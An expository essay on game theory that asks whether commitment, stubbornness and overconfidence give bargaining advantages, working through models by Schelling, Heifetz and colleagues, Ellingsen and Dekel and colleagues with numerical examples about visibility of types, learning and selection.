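# Do commitment advantages survive counterparts who learn, build reputations or walk away?

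## How a stubborn player gains, and what the basic result assumes

In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a commitment binds a player to a course of action whatever the other side does. This can help the player even though it removes options. Extra options never hurt someone deciding alone, but they can hurt a player facing another party, because the other party takes them into account. If a buyer cannot go above a certain price and the seller knows it, the seller has to choose between that price and no sale, and will take the price if it beats no sale.

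Economists first developed this idea for house sales, wage talks and tariffs, and later extended it to character. A person who is naturally stubborn, or who overrates their own strength, may end up with more than a clear-headed person would because others adjust to them. The classic results mostly describe a rival who can see what they face and responds once. It is much less clear that the gain survives when the rival learns from round to round, suspects a bluff or can deal with someone else, and theorists disagree about how general the gain is even without these complications.

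### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling examined the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. (Later authors usually cite it as 1960 because it became chapter 2 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*.) Suppose there is a range of prices at which both sides would rather deal than not, and both know the range. At any price in that range, one side would still give more ground if pushed, and the other knows it. These facts don't determine a price, so a side concedes because it thinks the other won't.

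A bargainer can therefore gain by making it worse for himself to concede. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to have it for $16,000. If he merely announces that he will go no higher, the seller has little reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller has seen the bet, the seller's best response (the action that gives the highest payoff against a given action of the other side) is to sell at $16,000, provided that this beats keeping the house.

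The committed side leaves the other with what Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to avoid the bad outcome. A driver who has sped up until he can no longer stop gets the road if the other driver realises this in time.

The conditions are demanding, and Schelling pointed out most of them himself. If the other side cannot see or understand a commitment, the player who made it has given up flexibility for nothing. The seller might find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. Two people who bargain by post may each sign a binding offer before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. The seller may also refuse out of spite. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short note from 1993, Schelling recalled having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.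 A participant's recollection doesn't test the idea, and he had conceded in the essay that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using the tactic deliberately or inadvertently.

The remark in Schelling's essay that mattered most for later work is that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. A negotiator who commits himself through a bet needs a notary and a third party who stays out of reach, while an obstinate man needs only a counterpart who knows what he is like.

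### Dividing 10

In a simple example, two players have 10 to divide, and each names a demand. If the demands total 10 or less, each player gets what it demanded; otherwise, both get nothing. A stubborn player always demands 7. A flexible player makes the demand that will get it the most, given what it expects the other to do. When it knows that it faces a stubborn player, it demands 3, since anything more would leave it with nothing. Two flexible players demand 5 each.

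| Payoff to the player in the row | Against a stubborn player | Against a flexible player |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0 | 7 |
| Flexible | 3 | 5 |

The 5–5 split is a convention, the obvious place for two players in identical positions to meet. Two flexible players who expected to settle at 6 and 4 would also have no reason to change their demands, because each demand is the best response to the other. But the convention determines how much a player gains by being stubborn, which here means getting 7 instead of 5. The payoffs in hawk-dove, a game from evolutionary biology, are ranked in the same order. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018), a survey, analyzes a version of that game in which flexible players choose at random between attacking and yielding when they meet each other. In its example, two flexible players average 2/3 each because they often fight,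 while a player who always attacks gets 4 against a flexible player who expects the attack. A stubborn player has more to gain when flexible players do worse against each other.

Seven is also less than a committed player could get. In whole units the maximum is 9, because a flexible player facing a demand of 9 still prefers 1 to nothing. Economists call this maximum the commitment payoff, or Stackelberg payoff, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed the timing of moves among a few competing firms. Real people might refuse the 1. Alger and Weibull note that people sometimes refuse unfair offers at a cost to themselves, which a flexible player as defined here never does.

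An overconfident player also gets 7, but for a different reason. It responds to what the other side does, but it overrates its own strength or the return to its own actions. If it wrongly believes that it would win 7 in court should talks break down, it will refuse anything less, and a flexible rival who knows about the belief settles for 3. Schelling described a similar case, in which someone making a threat may pretend to believe, mistakenly, that carrying it out would do them little harm. A player who sincerely holds the mistaken belief gets the same advantage without pretending.

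### From a tactic to a trait

Stubbornness and overconfidence are both dispositions, lasting tendencies that shape how a player acts. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, write a disposition as a gap between two quantities. Player $i$ acts so as to maximise a perceived payoff

$$U_i(x_i, x_j, \tau) = \Pi_i(x_i, x_j) + B_i(x_i, x_j, \tau)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two players' actions, $\Pi_i$ is what player $i$ really gets, $B_i$ is the bias and $\tau$ its strength. At $\tau = 0$ the bias vanishes and the player pursues its real payoff. Whatever the player thinks it is maximising, what it takes home is $\Pi_i$, and this real payoff is its fitness, the thing that decides which dispositions spread. The stubborn player is an extreme case, with a bias so strong that 7 looks best against everything.

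A bias changes a player's real payoff in two ways, which Heifetz and colleagues call the direct effect (through the player's own actions) and the indirect effect (through the actions of others). In the divide-10 game, two flexible players get 5 each. If one turns stubborn and demands 7 while the other still demands 5, the demands clash and the stubborn player's payoff falls from 5 to 0, a direct effect of -5. But the other player sees that its opponent has turned stubborn and cuts its own demand to 3, which raises the stubborn player's payoff from 0 to 7, an indirect effect of +7. The stubborn player gains 2 overall, but only because the other player adjusts.

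To find out which dispositions last, economists use a two-step method called the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Peleg credit to Güth and Yaari's work of 1992. The first step takes the dispositions as given and works out what each possible pair of players will do. The second step puts those actions into the real payoff function and compares the averages, and dispositions with a higher average make up a growing share of the population. Güth and Kliemt (1998) stress in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach* that evolutionary success depends on the players' choices but doesn't motivate them. Dispositions need not spread biologically. In *What to Maximize if You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2003) have in mind children who take after their parents by inheritance or upbringing, people who imitate the successful, and successful people who come to take part in a larger share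 of all dealings.

Step one gives the payoffs in the table above. For step two, suppose 1 in every 100 players is stubborn and pairs are drawn at random. A stubborn player then meets a flexible one 99% of the time and averages 6.93, while a flexible player averages 4.98, so stubborn players become more common.

A population is evolutionarily stable if a small group of newcomers with another disposition cannot displace it. Alger and Weibull's formal version requires that, when newcomers are few enough, residents earn more on average than newcomers in every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of play in which each player is already doing the best it can by its own preferences. As just shown, an all-flexible population fails this test. An all-stubborn population also fails, because everyone in it gets 0 while a flexible newcomer gets 3 from nearly every meeting. If these are the only two dispositions,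 one should therefore expect a mixture.

The method has no built-in bias towards toughness. Güth and Yaari applied it to a simple game between two players who knew each other's preferences, and found that reciprocity was stable. Alger and Weibull take that result, too, as confirming Schelling's point about commitment.

### What the basic result assumes

That a stubborn player earns more than a flexible one depends on five assumptions, and the arithmetic above used all of them.

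1. The rival can see the stubborn player's type before acting. A rival who cannot see it may demand 5 and leave both with nothing, though one who fears the worst may also give way without proof.
2. The rival responds once. Over many rounds a stubborn player can build a record that makes its demand believable, but the rival also gets the time to hold out and see what holding out achieves.
3. The rival takes the type as fixed. Doubt on this score gives the rival a reason to wait for the firmness to crack, and it also gives flexible players a reason to pose as stubborn ones and collect 7.
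4. The rival cannot leave. With 5 on offer elsewhere it has no reason to accept 3, whereas a rival with nothing better than 2 to go to will take the 3 as before.
5. Stubborn players are rare. As their number grows they run into each other and get 0, although where types are hard to read, a larger number of them also gives everyone else more reason to yield.

Much of the literature builds the third assumption into its definitions. In the standard bargaining models, as Sanktjohanser describes them, the stubborn party always makes the same demand, never accepts less and has no choice in the matter. The fourth assumption applies beyond a single meeting, because the two-step method as applied above draws pairs at random, so a player's disposition doesn't affect whom it meets. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) calls the method incomplete because preferences also affect who matches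 with whom, and the matching affects which preferences spread.

### Three positions

Heifetz and colleagues argued in 2003 that in almost every game, some degree of almost any bias raises a player's real payoff by changing how opponents play. They concluded that selection will not leave a population of unbiased players, and that overconfident players can become more common at their expense.

Others hold that the advantage depends on types being visible. Alger and Weibull report that when types are private and members of a large population meet at random, players who pursue their own real payoff are stable against every type that behaves differently. They also report that a stubborn player in this setting loses payoff directly from its demand, while its counterparts do not adjust their behavior.

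A third view is that only moderate firmness survives. In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) lets obstinate players compete with players who adapt to their opponent. He finds that when the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours the obstinate players who insist on at least half. The outcome is an equal split, so the player who demands 7 dies out.

The first two views are closer than they sound. Heifetz and colleagues derive their main result for players who observe each other's preferences perfectly, and Alger and Weibull agree that pure self-interest is unstable in virtually all games in that case. They disagree about how observable preferences must be for this to hold. Heifetz and colleagues extend their claim to preferences that players observe only some of the time, or with noise, but only in a worked example, because the general case has too many equilibria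 to analyse in the same way.

The general result is only that some degree of some bias benefits a player, which does not imply that demanding 7 does. It also leaves open how large the bias may grow and even its direction. Heifetz and colleagues note that a little spite will typically hurt a player in games where a little altruism helps. Alger and Weibull report that altruism emerges where more effort from one player makes effort more worthwhile for the other, as in hunting big game together, and spite emerges where it makes effort less worthwhile.

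Ellingsen's result depends instead on which other dispositions are present and how sure everyone is about what they are dividing. A demand of 7 does well among players who give way and badly among players who hold out for 5, and Ellingsen's model includes both kinds. His adaptable players reappear when the environment is noisy enough. But Ellingsen (1995), the working-paper version of *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, notes that flexibility attracts greediness, and that with some probability the two sides end in conflict.

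## The case that selection favours overconfident and tough players

Heifetz and colleagues base their case on small biases, which are much less risky than demanding 7 out of 10 and getting nothing if the other side doesn't give way. When a player is already doing the best it can, a small mistake barely lowers its payoff, because payoffs are nearly flat around their peak. A firm that sells 1% more than its most profitable quantity loses almost no profit from the error itself, but its rival may respond by cutting back, which raises the firm's profit noticeably. So a slight bias in the right direction earns more through the rival's reaction than it loses through the player's own error.

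### Two firms, one of them too optimistic

In *The dynamic evolution of preferences* they work this through for a game in which two players each choose an action, such as a level of effort or investment. It is easiest to follow as a market in which two firms each decide how much to sell. Firm $i$'s real profit is

$$\Pi_i = (\alpha - b\,x_j - x_i)\,x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the quantity it sells and $x_j$ the quantity its rival sells. The bracket is the profit on each unit. It starts at $\alpha$ and falls by 1 for every unit the firm sells and by $b$ for every unit the rival sells, with $b$ somewhere between −1 and 1. An optimist overrates $\alpha$ by an amount $\tau$ and chooses its quantity accordingly. A realist has $\tau = 0$, and a pessimist has a negative $\tau$.

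Given the rival's quantity, a firm thinks its profit peaks at $x_i = (\alpha + \tau_i - b\,x_j)/2$, so an optimist sells $\tau/2$ more than a realist would in its place. When both firms choose this way and each allows correctly for the other, firm $i$ sells

$$x_i = \frac{2(\alpha+\tau_i) - b(\alpha+\tau_j)}{4-b^2}$$

When $\alpha = 10$ and $b = 0.5$, two realists sell 4 each and earn 16 each. If one of them is instead an optimist with $\tau = 0.53$, it sells 4.28, and its rival, knowing it faces an optimist, cuts back to 3.93. Had the rival stayed at 4, overselling would have lowered the optimist's profit by 0.08, to 15.92. The rival's cut adds 0.15, so the optimist earns 16.07.

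That is a gain of less than half a percent, and a larger bias doesn't increase it. With $\tau = 1$ the optimist earns 16.02, and with $\tau = 2$ it earns 15.54, less than a realist. The loss from the mistake grows with the square of the bias while the benefit grows roughly in proportion to it, so the benefit is larger only when the bias is small. Heifetz and colleagues therefore describe the winners as "cautiously" optimistic.

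A firm that could publicly fix its quantity before the rival moved would choose 4.29 and earn the commitment payoff, which is also 16.07 to two decimals. A realist could announce 4.29 too, but it would be tempted to break its word, because once the rival has settled at 3.93, the most profitable quantity is 4.02, which earns 16.14. Like Schelling's truly obstinate man, the optimist feels no such temptation, because it believes its high quantity is the best one.

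### Where selection takes the population

To find out which bias wins in the long run, Heifetz and colleagues use the indirect evolutionary approach, treating the bias itself as a move in a second game played for real profits. Against a rival with bias $\tau_j$, the most profitable bias is

$$\tau_i = \frac{b^2\left(2\alpha - b(\alpha+\tau_j)\right)}{4(2-b^2)}$$

With the numbers above this comes to about $0.536 - 0.018\,\tau_j$, which barely depends on the rival. Suppose that the population starts with every bias from −10 to 10. Whatever rival a firm meets, its best bias lies between 0.36 and 0.71, so a firm with a bias outside that range always earns less than one at the nearer end of it. Such firms dwindle. Once nearly all the remaining firms lie between 0.36 and 0.71, the best bias lies between 0.523 and 0.529, and firms outside that narrower range dwindle in turn. The squeeze continues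 until one bias is left, the one that is the best reply to itself. Setting $\tau_i = \tau_j$ and solving gives

$$\hat\tau = \frac{b^2\alpha}{4+2b-b^2}$$

which is 0.53 in the example. Heifetz and colleagues prove that the population converges on this value from any starting mixture that includes the whole range of biases, and under any process in which types with higher average real payoffs grow faster. That is stronger than showing that a population of optimists can resist a few newcomers, which was what most earlier work had shown, because it also establishes that selection leads there. Realists die out however common they are at the start.

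How much this matters depends on $b$. The table gives a firm's real payoff in four situations, with $\alpha = 10$. Each optimist has the bias on which the population converges.

| | $b=0.5$ (mild competition) | $b=0.9$ (close competition) | $b=-0.5$ (each helps the other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias the population converges on | 0.53 | 1.62 | 0.91 |
| Realist among realists | 16.00 | 11.89 | 44.44 |
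| Lone optimist among realists | 16.07 | 12.70 | 44.64 |
| Optimist among optimists | 15.51 | 9.56 | 46.28 |
| Lone realist among optimists | 15.44 | 8.94 | 46.08 |

In both competitive columns the population ends up worse off. When $b = 0.9$, firms that have all become optimists earn about a fifth less than if they had all stayed realistic, yet a lone realist among them would earn even less. The right-hand column describes something more like joint work, in which one player's effort raises the return to the other's. Optimism makes a player work harder, the partner responds by working harder too, and everyone gains. Selection favours optimism in both cases because it makes a rival do less and a partner do more, which in each case benefits the optimist. The bias disappears only when $b$ is exactly 0, so that neither player affects the other.

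### A rival who only watches

So far the rival has known that it faced an optimist. Heifetz and colleagues remark that it need not know this if the two firms interact for a while. Suppose both firms start by selling 4, and each then chooses its best reply to what the other sold in the previous round. In the next round the optimist sells 4.26 while the rival still sells 4, and the optimist earns 15.93. In the round after that, the rival responds to 4.26 by selling 3.93, and the optimist's profit rises to 16.07. Two rounds later, both quantities match, to two decimals, those the firms choose when they know each other's types.

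The optimist does badly in one round and makes up for it in the next. The rival needs only the record of quantities, and never learns why the optimist sells so much or even that it holds a false belief. The quantities settle because each firm responds to a change in the other's quantity with a smaller change in its own, here a quarter as large. Heifetz and colleagues add that this supports their approach as long as selection among types is slower than the players' adjustment to each other.

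Two strangers who meet once have no record of each other, and in a variant where players never observe types the bias dies out. The rival in this process is also naive. It replies to its opponent's last quantity and never considers holding its own quantity at 4 for a few rounds, although doing so would gain it nothing against an optimist who can't be moved.

### Almost every game

In the companion paper, *What to Maximize if You Must*, Heifetz and colleagues argue that the result doesn't depend on the special form of the two-firm market. Consider any two-player game in which actions vary continuously, and ask how an unbiased player's real payoff changes as it acquires a slight bias:

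$$\frac{d\Pi_i}{d\tau} = \frac{\partial \Pi_i}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dx_i}{d\tau} + \frac{\partial \Pi_i}{\partial x_j}\,\frac{dx_j}{d\tau}$$

The first product is the direct effect, which is zero at the start because an unbiased player has already chosen the action that maximises its payoff given what the other player does. The second is the indirect effect, which is zero only if the other player doesn't react or its reaction doesn't affect the first player's payoff. When the indirect effect isn't zero, a small bias with the same sign raises the player's payoff. A population then cannot end up wholly unbiased, since someone with that bias would do better than everyone else.

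"Almost every game" means that the exceptions make up a vanishingly small share of all smooth combinations of payoffs and biases, just as a number drawn at random from a continuous range is almost never exactly 3. In the two-firm market the exception is $b = 0$. One can fairly object that the games people face are not drawn at random. Pruning a tree or estimating how long a drive will take involves no opponent, so $b$ is exactly 0, and such tasks are common.

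The result also needs payoffs that change smoothly and an equilibrium that isn't at the edge of what players can do. Heifetz and colleagues note that their method does not apply to games with a short list of possible actions. Dividing 10 also fails the smoothness requirement. A player who demands 5.1 from someone demanding 5 gets 0 instead of 5, so a tiny excess loses as much as a large one unless the other side gives way. The theorem gives no prediction for games repeated without end, because they have so many equilibria that no one can tell which one a small bias would disturb.

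The theorem also applies to traits other than overconfidence. In the same two-firm market, Heifetz and colleagues replace the false belief with a concern for the other firm's profit. For moderate values of $b$, the population then converges on a weight of $-b/(2+b)$ on that profit. With $b = 0.25$, every firm behaves as if each dollar its rival earned cost it about 11 cents. Like optimism, this spite makes a firm sell more than an unbiased firm would. Which of the two traits spreads depends on which variations are present in the population, and the theory does not predict that.

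The psychological evidence therefore gives the argument only limited support. Heifetz and colleagues cite studies that found overconfidence among physicians, engineers, entrepreneurs, negotiators and managers, and present their model as an explanation. The model fits negotiators well but, on its own, fits physicians badly, because a physician's confidence in a diagnosis does not affect the disease. People could still acquire overconfidence in dealings with rivals and carry it into work where it only does harm. That explanation would be more convincing if people were shown to be more overconfident where rivals observe them, but the cited studies do not make that comparison.

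### Toughness when there are gains to lose

Bargaining seems a natural setting for this argument, but the flat peak is hardest to find there. It reappears when bargainers are unsure what a deal is worth to the other side. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, start from experiments in which people ask more for a thing they own than they would have paid for it, and in which each side's idea of a fair settlement favours itself. They take these findings to suggest that people enter a tough state of mind when they have to make a stand against someone else. In their model, bargainers who differ in toughness, which opponents can observe, meet at random and bargain under what they call a salient class of mechanisms. In the long run, the population consists of moderately tough individuals.

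A simple sale, which is not their model, shows why the degree should be moderate. A seller for whom an item has no value names a price, and a buyer takes it or leaves it. The item's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $120, and only the buyer knows it. If the buyer accepts every price below that value, the seller does best to ask $60, and the buyer gains $15 on average. If the buyer is slightly tough, it turns down any deal that would leave it with less than $2. At a price of $60, this costs the buyer less than 2 cents on average, because the deals it now refuses would have gained it very little. But a seller who knows about the toughness lowers the price to $59, and the buyer's average gain rises to about $15.49.

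In this example, the buyer does best by insisting on a gain of at least $40, much more than $2. This brings the price down to $40 and earns the buyer $20 on average. If the buyer is any tougher, it loses more from missed deals than it saves from the lower price, and a buyer who insisted on $120 would never buy anything. The seller's average revenue falls from $30 to about $13, a loss of nearly $17 compared with the buyer's gain of $5, and the chance of a sale falls from a half to a third.

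Selection can favour toughness despite that loss. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) reports that tough behaviour survives in a two-stage version of the game in which both sides name demands, and that this may waste almost all of the surplus. The same paper finds that selection eliminates toughness in the ultimatum game, where one side makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it, unless the proposer directly observes the responder's commitment to rejecting low offers. The same happens in the sale above, which is close to an ultimatum game. If the seller can't tell tough buyers from others, it keeps asking $60, and being tough only makes the buyer lose deals.

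### Contests over a prize

*The evolution of overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) gives a different reason why overconfidence might spread, one that doesn't depend on the rival adjusting to the bias. In its model, two individuals may each claim a resource. Each has a possibly inflated belief about its own strength and an imperfect impression of the other's, and claims the resource if it believes it is the stronger. A lone claimant takes the resource unopposed. If both claim it, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one wins. Overconfidence spreads in this model as long as the resource is valuable enough relative to the harm from fighting.

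The condition makes sense because a player can make two mistakes. It can miss the prize by staying out of a contest it would have won, or bear the cost of fighting in one it loses. Suppose the prize is worth ten times the cost of fighting, and a player has a 45% chance of beating a rival who is certain to claim. Entering is worth 3.5 times the cost of fighting on average, but an accurate player who claims only when it is probably the stronger stays out. An overconfident player enters and does better. When the prize is small relative to the cost of fighting, underconfidence does better.

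But overconfidence helps in this model only because players decide by comparing strengths. A player who knew that its chances were 45% and weighed them against the stakes would also enter, without deceiving itself. The model therefore gives a reason to expect overconfidence in creatures that decide this way, but much less reason to expect it in an agent that calculates expected payoffs.

Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016), in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, use a similar contest but let players misrepresent their strength to others as well as to themselves. Each player has a fixed true strength. Overconfidence is the amount a player adds to that strength when estimating it, and bluffing is the amount it adds when displaying it. A player claims the prize if its estimate of its own strength exceeds the strength its opponent displays, with an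 adjustment for how ready the group as a whole is to fight.

Overconfidence and bluffing each help a player only in combination with the other. Suppose a player of strength 0.4 faces an honest and accurate player of strength 0.6, in a group that is neither eager for fights nor shy of them. If the weaker player is only overconfident, by 0.4, it claims the prize, but the stronger player sees that it is weaker and claims too, and the weaker player loses the fight. If it only bluffs, by 0.3, the stronger player backs off, but the weaker player expects to lose and stays out too, so nobody takes the prize. If it does both, it takes the prize unopposed.

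Li and colleagues simulated populations of 10,000 to 100,000 players on networks. Each player collects payoffs from its neighbours and tends to copy the biases of a neighbour who did better. When biases change only through imitation, players who bluff little disappear first. Among the heavy bluffers who remain, the more overconfident do better, until the whole population is stuck at high levels of bluffing and overconfidence.

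They then added exposure. A player who loses an open fight reveals its real worth, and with some probability its overconfidence and bluffing both drop to the lowest levels in the population. This keeps the population from ever settling. In a run where exposure was certain and the group inclined to fight, almost half the players were exposed early on. Later, the balance kept shifting between players with little of either bias and players who combined heavy bluffing with moderate overconfidence. In every setting they tried, bluffing ended up higher than overconfidence.

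Exposure has little effect unless there are fights to expose people. A higher probability of exposure reduced both biases only slightly, whereas a greater readiness to fight reduced them a great deal. In a group that avoided fights, both biases rose to their maximum. When exposure was certain and readiness to fight was strong, overconfidence almost disappeared, whatever the ratio of the prize to the cost of a fight. That ratio also made little difference to overconfidence in the other runs, although it is decisive in Johnson and Fowler's model.

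In these simulations, strong players became more overconfident than weak ones and bluffed more, because they seldom lost a fight and so were seldom found out. The results don't show what happens when people learn, though. When a player is exposed, it doesn't discover its strength. Instead, a rule of the simulation resets its biases, so exposure lowers them by design. The player hardly loses a reputation in the usual sense either, because nobody remembers the episode. At its next turn it may copy a neighbour's bluff, and the others will take the new display at face value.

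### When the optimist looks at its accounts

In every round, the optimistic firm sells 4.28 against its rival's 3.93 and expects a profit of 4.28 on each unit, but receives 3.75. If chance plays no part in the market, it can work out from one round's accounts that $\alpha$ is 10, not 10.53. If it corrects the mistake and keeps choosing its best reply, it will sell 4 again once the rival has readjusted, and its profit will return to 16. An overconfident player that learns its own strength therefore loses its advantage in this model.

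Heifetz and colleagues accept that but draw the opposite conclusion. Psychologists have documented that people cling to beliefs despite contrary evidence and look for evidence that agrees with them. If a firm that refuses to learn earns 16.07 and one that learns earns 16, refusing to learn will spread, and they see no reason to believe that individuals will eventually update their beliefs as probability theory requires.

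The difficulty is that a player that ignores evidence about rivals will probably ignore other evidence too. Heifetz and colleagues address this in an extension where some tasks involve no rival. With $\alpha = 10$ and $b = 0.5$ as before, the bias on which the population converges falls from 0.53 to 0.26 when half of all tasks are solo, and to 0.05 when nine in ten are. It stays above zero as long as some tasks involve a rival. But the extension still assumes a fixed bias, so a player cannot be accurate on solo tasks and optimistic against rivals. A player that could do both would lose nothing on its solo tasks. The losses would be far larger than the extension allows for if a player refused to learn about anything, including things unrelated to its own strength.

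Market noise helps the optimist by making small errors hard to detect. Suppose the profit on each unit varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 2. A firm that honestly tracked its results would need nearly 60 rounds before an error of 0.53 stood out at two standard errors, and it would collect the benefit in the meantime. Selection favours small biases, which are also the ones that survive learning longest. However, the same noise makes the benefit hard for potential imitators to see. The optimist's advantage is 0.07 a round, in profits that now swing by 8 or 9. This doesn't matter in the theory, where types grow according to their average payoff in an infinitely large population, but it would matter to a few dozen firms that imitate whoever did well last year.

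Experience doesn't seem to reduce overconfidence among traders. Kyle and Wang showed in 1997 that overconfident traders can do well in a market with two informed traders. Heifetz and colleagues, who extend that result to their own dynamic setting, cite some evidence that experienced traders may be more overconfident than newcomers. This could be because the market rewards overconfidence, or because traders who had been lucky stayed in the business and credited their own skill. Comparing experienced traders with newcomers can't distinguish between these explanations.

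The results so far concern an optimist that learns while its rival only reacts. Both sides may delay agreement when each expects the other to learn. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) studies two bargainers who are both too optimistic about their bargaining power, measured by how often each will get to make the offers. Optimism alone doesn't delay agreement in this model, and if learning is slow enough, the two settle at once. But if they expect events to be informative, each prefers to wait for evidence it thinks will persuade the other. They then reach agreement at a particular date and never earlier, and that date can be arbitrarily far off if they are patient enough.

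Suppose two sides again have 10 to divide. Next round an outside appraisal will show which side has the stronger case, and the stronger side will get 8 and the weaker 2. Each side is 80% sure that the appraisal will favour it, so each expects 6.8. If a payoff next round is worth 0.9 of the same payoff now (the discount factor), each side wants at least 6.12 to settle today. Together they want 12.24, which is more than the 10 available, so they wait, even though waiting reduces the value of what they share by a tenth. If each put its chances at 50%, both would settle today for anything above 4.5. If the appraisal were five rounds away, even the optimists would settle now, because 6.8 at that distance is worth only about 4 today.

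In this example neither side profits from its optimism. Averaged over the two possible outcomes of the appraisal, each gets 4.5 when it could have had 5. The overconfident player who expects to win 7 in court does profit, because its rival treats that confidence as fixed and settles for 3. If the rival instead knows that the confidence will collapse next round and that they will then split the 10 evenly, waiting is worth 4.5 to it, and it turns down the 3. With the same discount factor, it would also wait if the collapse were two, three or four rounds away. The rival is better off taking the 3 today only if it expects the other side to stay overconfident for at least five rounds.

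## The case that the advantage depends on visible types

In the cases so far, the rival either knew what kind of player it faced or had watched it for long enough to react as if it knew. Without that knowledge, an optimistic firm or a player who demands 7 is still harmed by its bias but gains no advantage from it. Economists who consider the advantage fragile also argue that biased players may not last even where everyone's type is visible, because newcomers who recognise one another can do better.

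### When nobody can see types

*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) combines both objections in one model. Pairs drawn at random from a large population play a game with a finite list of actions. Players may have any preferences over the outcomes, and real payoffs determine which preferences spread. A player sees its opponent's preferences always, never, or with some probability in between.

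If players never see each other's preferences, the indirect effect is zero. Suppose everyone in the population chooses an action that isn't the best response to what the others do. A newcomer who pursues its real payoff meets the same behaviour as everyone else but responds better, so it earns more and spreads. A stable outcome must therefore be a Nash equilibrium of the real game, in which each player's action earns the most it can against the other's. Dekel and colleagues also show that every strict Nash equilibrium, where a player who changed action would earn less, is stable.

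In the two-firm market with $\alpha = 10$ and $b = 0.5$, a lone realist does worse than the optimists around it when types are visible. The optimists know it will cut back, so they raise their own quantity from 4.21 to 4.28. When types are invisible, they stay at 4.21. The realist then sells 3.95 and earns 15.58, more than the optimists' 15.51, so selection favours realism.

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion for a society that divides into subgroups. When players can't see types, a population whose members pursue their own real payoffs is locally stable in essentially any standard environment, meaning that it recovers from a small influx of other types. In a large set of environments it is also globally stable, meaning that selection leads to it even from distant starting points. An earlier version of the paper adds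 that when types are visible, the same population may be globally unstable if the subgroups are large enough.

The result for invisible types requires many subgroups, and the two-firm market suggests why. An optimist that nobody recognises sells 4.26 against a realist's 4 and earns 15.93, a loss of 0.07. Its rival loses 0.53 and earns 15.47. If these two firms were the whole population, the optimist would earn more, and firms that imitate the higher earner would copy it. With ten or more firms playing in pairs, the others average more than 15.93 and the optimist falls behind. So an invisible bias can spread in a small population if it hurts rivals more than it hurts its owner.

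### How much visibility is enough

In the divide-10 game, suppose a flexible player recognises a stubborn one with probability $q$ (the observability) and then demands 3. Otherwise it assumes its opponent is flexible and demands 5. A stubborn player gets 7 if recognised and nothing otherwise. When stubborn players are rare, they meet almost only flexible ones, so they average $7q$ and flexible players average 5. Stubborn players therefore spread only if $q$ exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

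A more modest demand needs more visibility. A player who always demands 6 spreads only if $q$ exceeds 5/6, while for a demand of 9 the threshold is 5/9, provided the other side will settle for 1. A greedier player can fail more often and still spread because it gains more when the opponent yields and forfeits the same 5 when the opponent doesn't.

Above the threshold, stubborn players grow in number until they meet each other often enough to cancel their advantage. If their share of the population is $s$, the two kinds do equally well when

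$$7q(1-s) = 5(1-s) + 3qs, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{7q-5}{10q-5}$$

They make up 40% of the population with perfect recognition, 20% at $q = 0.8$, and only 10% at $q = 0.75$.

All this assumes that stubborn players start out rare. If they already make up more than 40% of a population where nobody can tell types apart, demanding 5 earns less than 3 on average, so a flexible player does better to demand 3. Play can then settle into a mix where four in seven demands are for 7 and the rest are for 3. Both demands earn 3 on average, so this is a Nash equilibrium, as the result for unseen preferences requires. Stubborn players sometimes get 7 from strangers in this equilibrium, but on average they do no better than anyone else, and everyone does worse than under an even split. A few newcomers couldn't shift a population to this equilibrium if it already splits evenly.

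There is no such threshold when a small bias costs very little. Heifetz and colleagues extend their two-firm market to the case where firms see each other's types in only a fraction $q$ of meetings and in the rest know only the average type in the population. The bias on which the population converges becomes

$$\hat\tau = \frac{2q\,b^2\alpha}{8+4b-2b^2-(1-q)b^3}$$

This is the same bias as for firms that spend a fraction $1-q$ of their time on solo tasks, because in both cases, in that fraction of a firm's dealings, the bias affects only its owner's choices. With the usual numbers, the bias is again 0.26 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.05 at $q = 0.1$, and it reaches zero only if $q$ is zero or the firms don't affect each other.

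A bias can therefore survive at low visibility, but it brings almost no advantage. At $q = 0.1$, when nearly everyone else is a realist, an optimist with a bias of 0.05 earns less than 0.001 more per meeting than a realist, on a profit of 16.

### Newcomers who recognise one another

When everyone can see everyone's preferences, Dekel and colleagues find that a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that two players who behave alike could not both earn more by behaving differently. Their theorem covers games with a finite number of actions, but the same reasoning applies to the two-firm market. Two optimists each sell 4.21 and earn 15.51, whereas two firms that each sold 3.33 would each earn 16.67. Suppose a few newcomers sell 4.21 when they meet an optimist and 3.33 when they meet one another. They earn as much as optimists do against optimists and more against one another, so their average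 is higher however few they are.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, describe a player that is indifferent among all outcomes. Any action is a best response for it, so it can copy incumbents and cooperate with its own kind without acting against its preferences. Earlier work called this strategy the "secret handshake". No such player exists in the main model of Heifetz and colleagues, because everyone has some degree of the same bias. Their proof that optimism takes over therefore shows only which degree of that bias wins.

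So the optimists fail the test for unseen preferences, because 4.21 isn't a best response in real profits. They also fail the test for seen preferences. Realists fail that test too, because 16 is less than 16.67. Efficiency doesn't guarantee stability. For example, two flexible players who split 10 evenly are efficient, but visible stubborn players still invade them.

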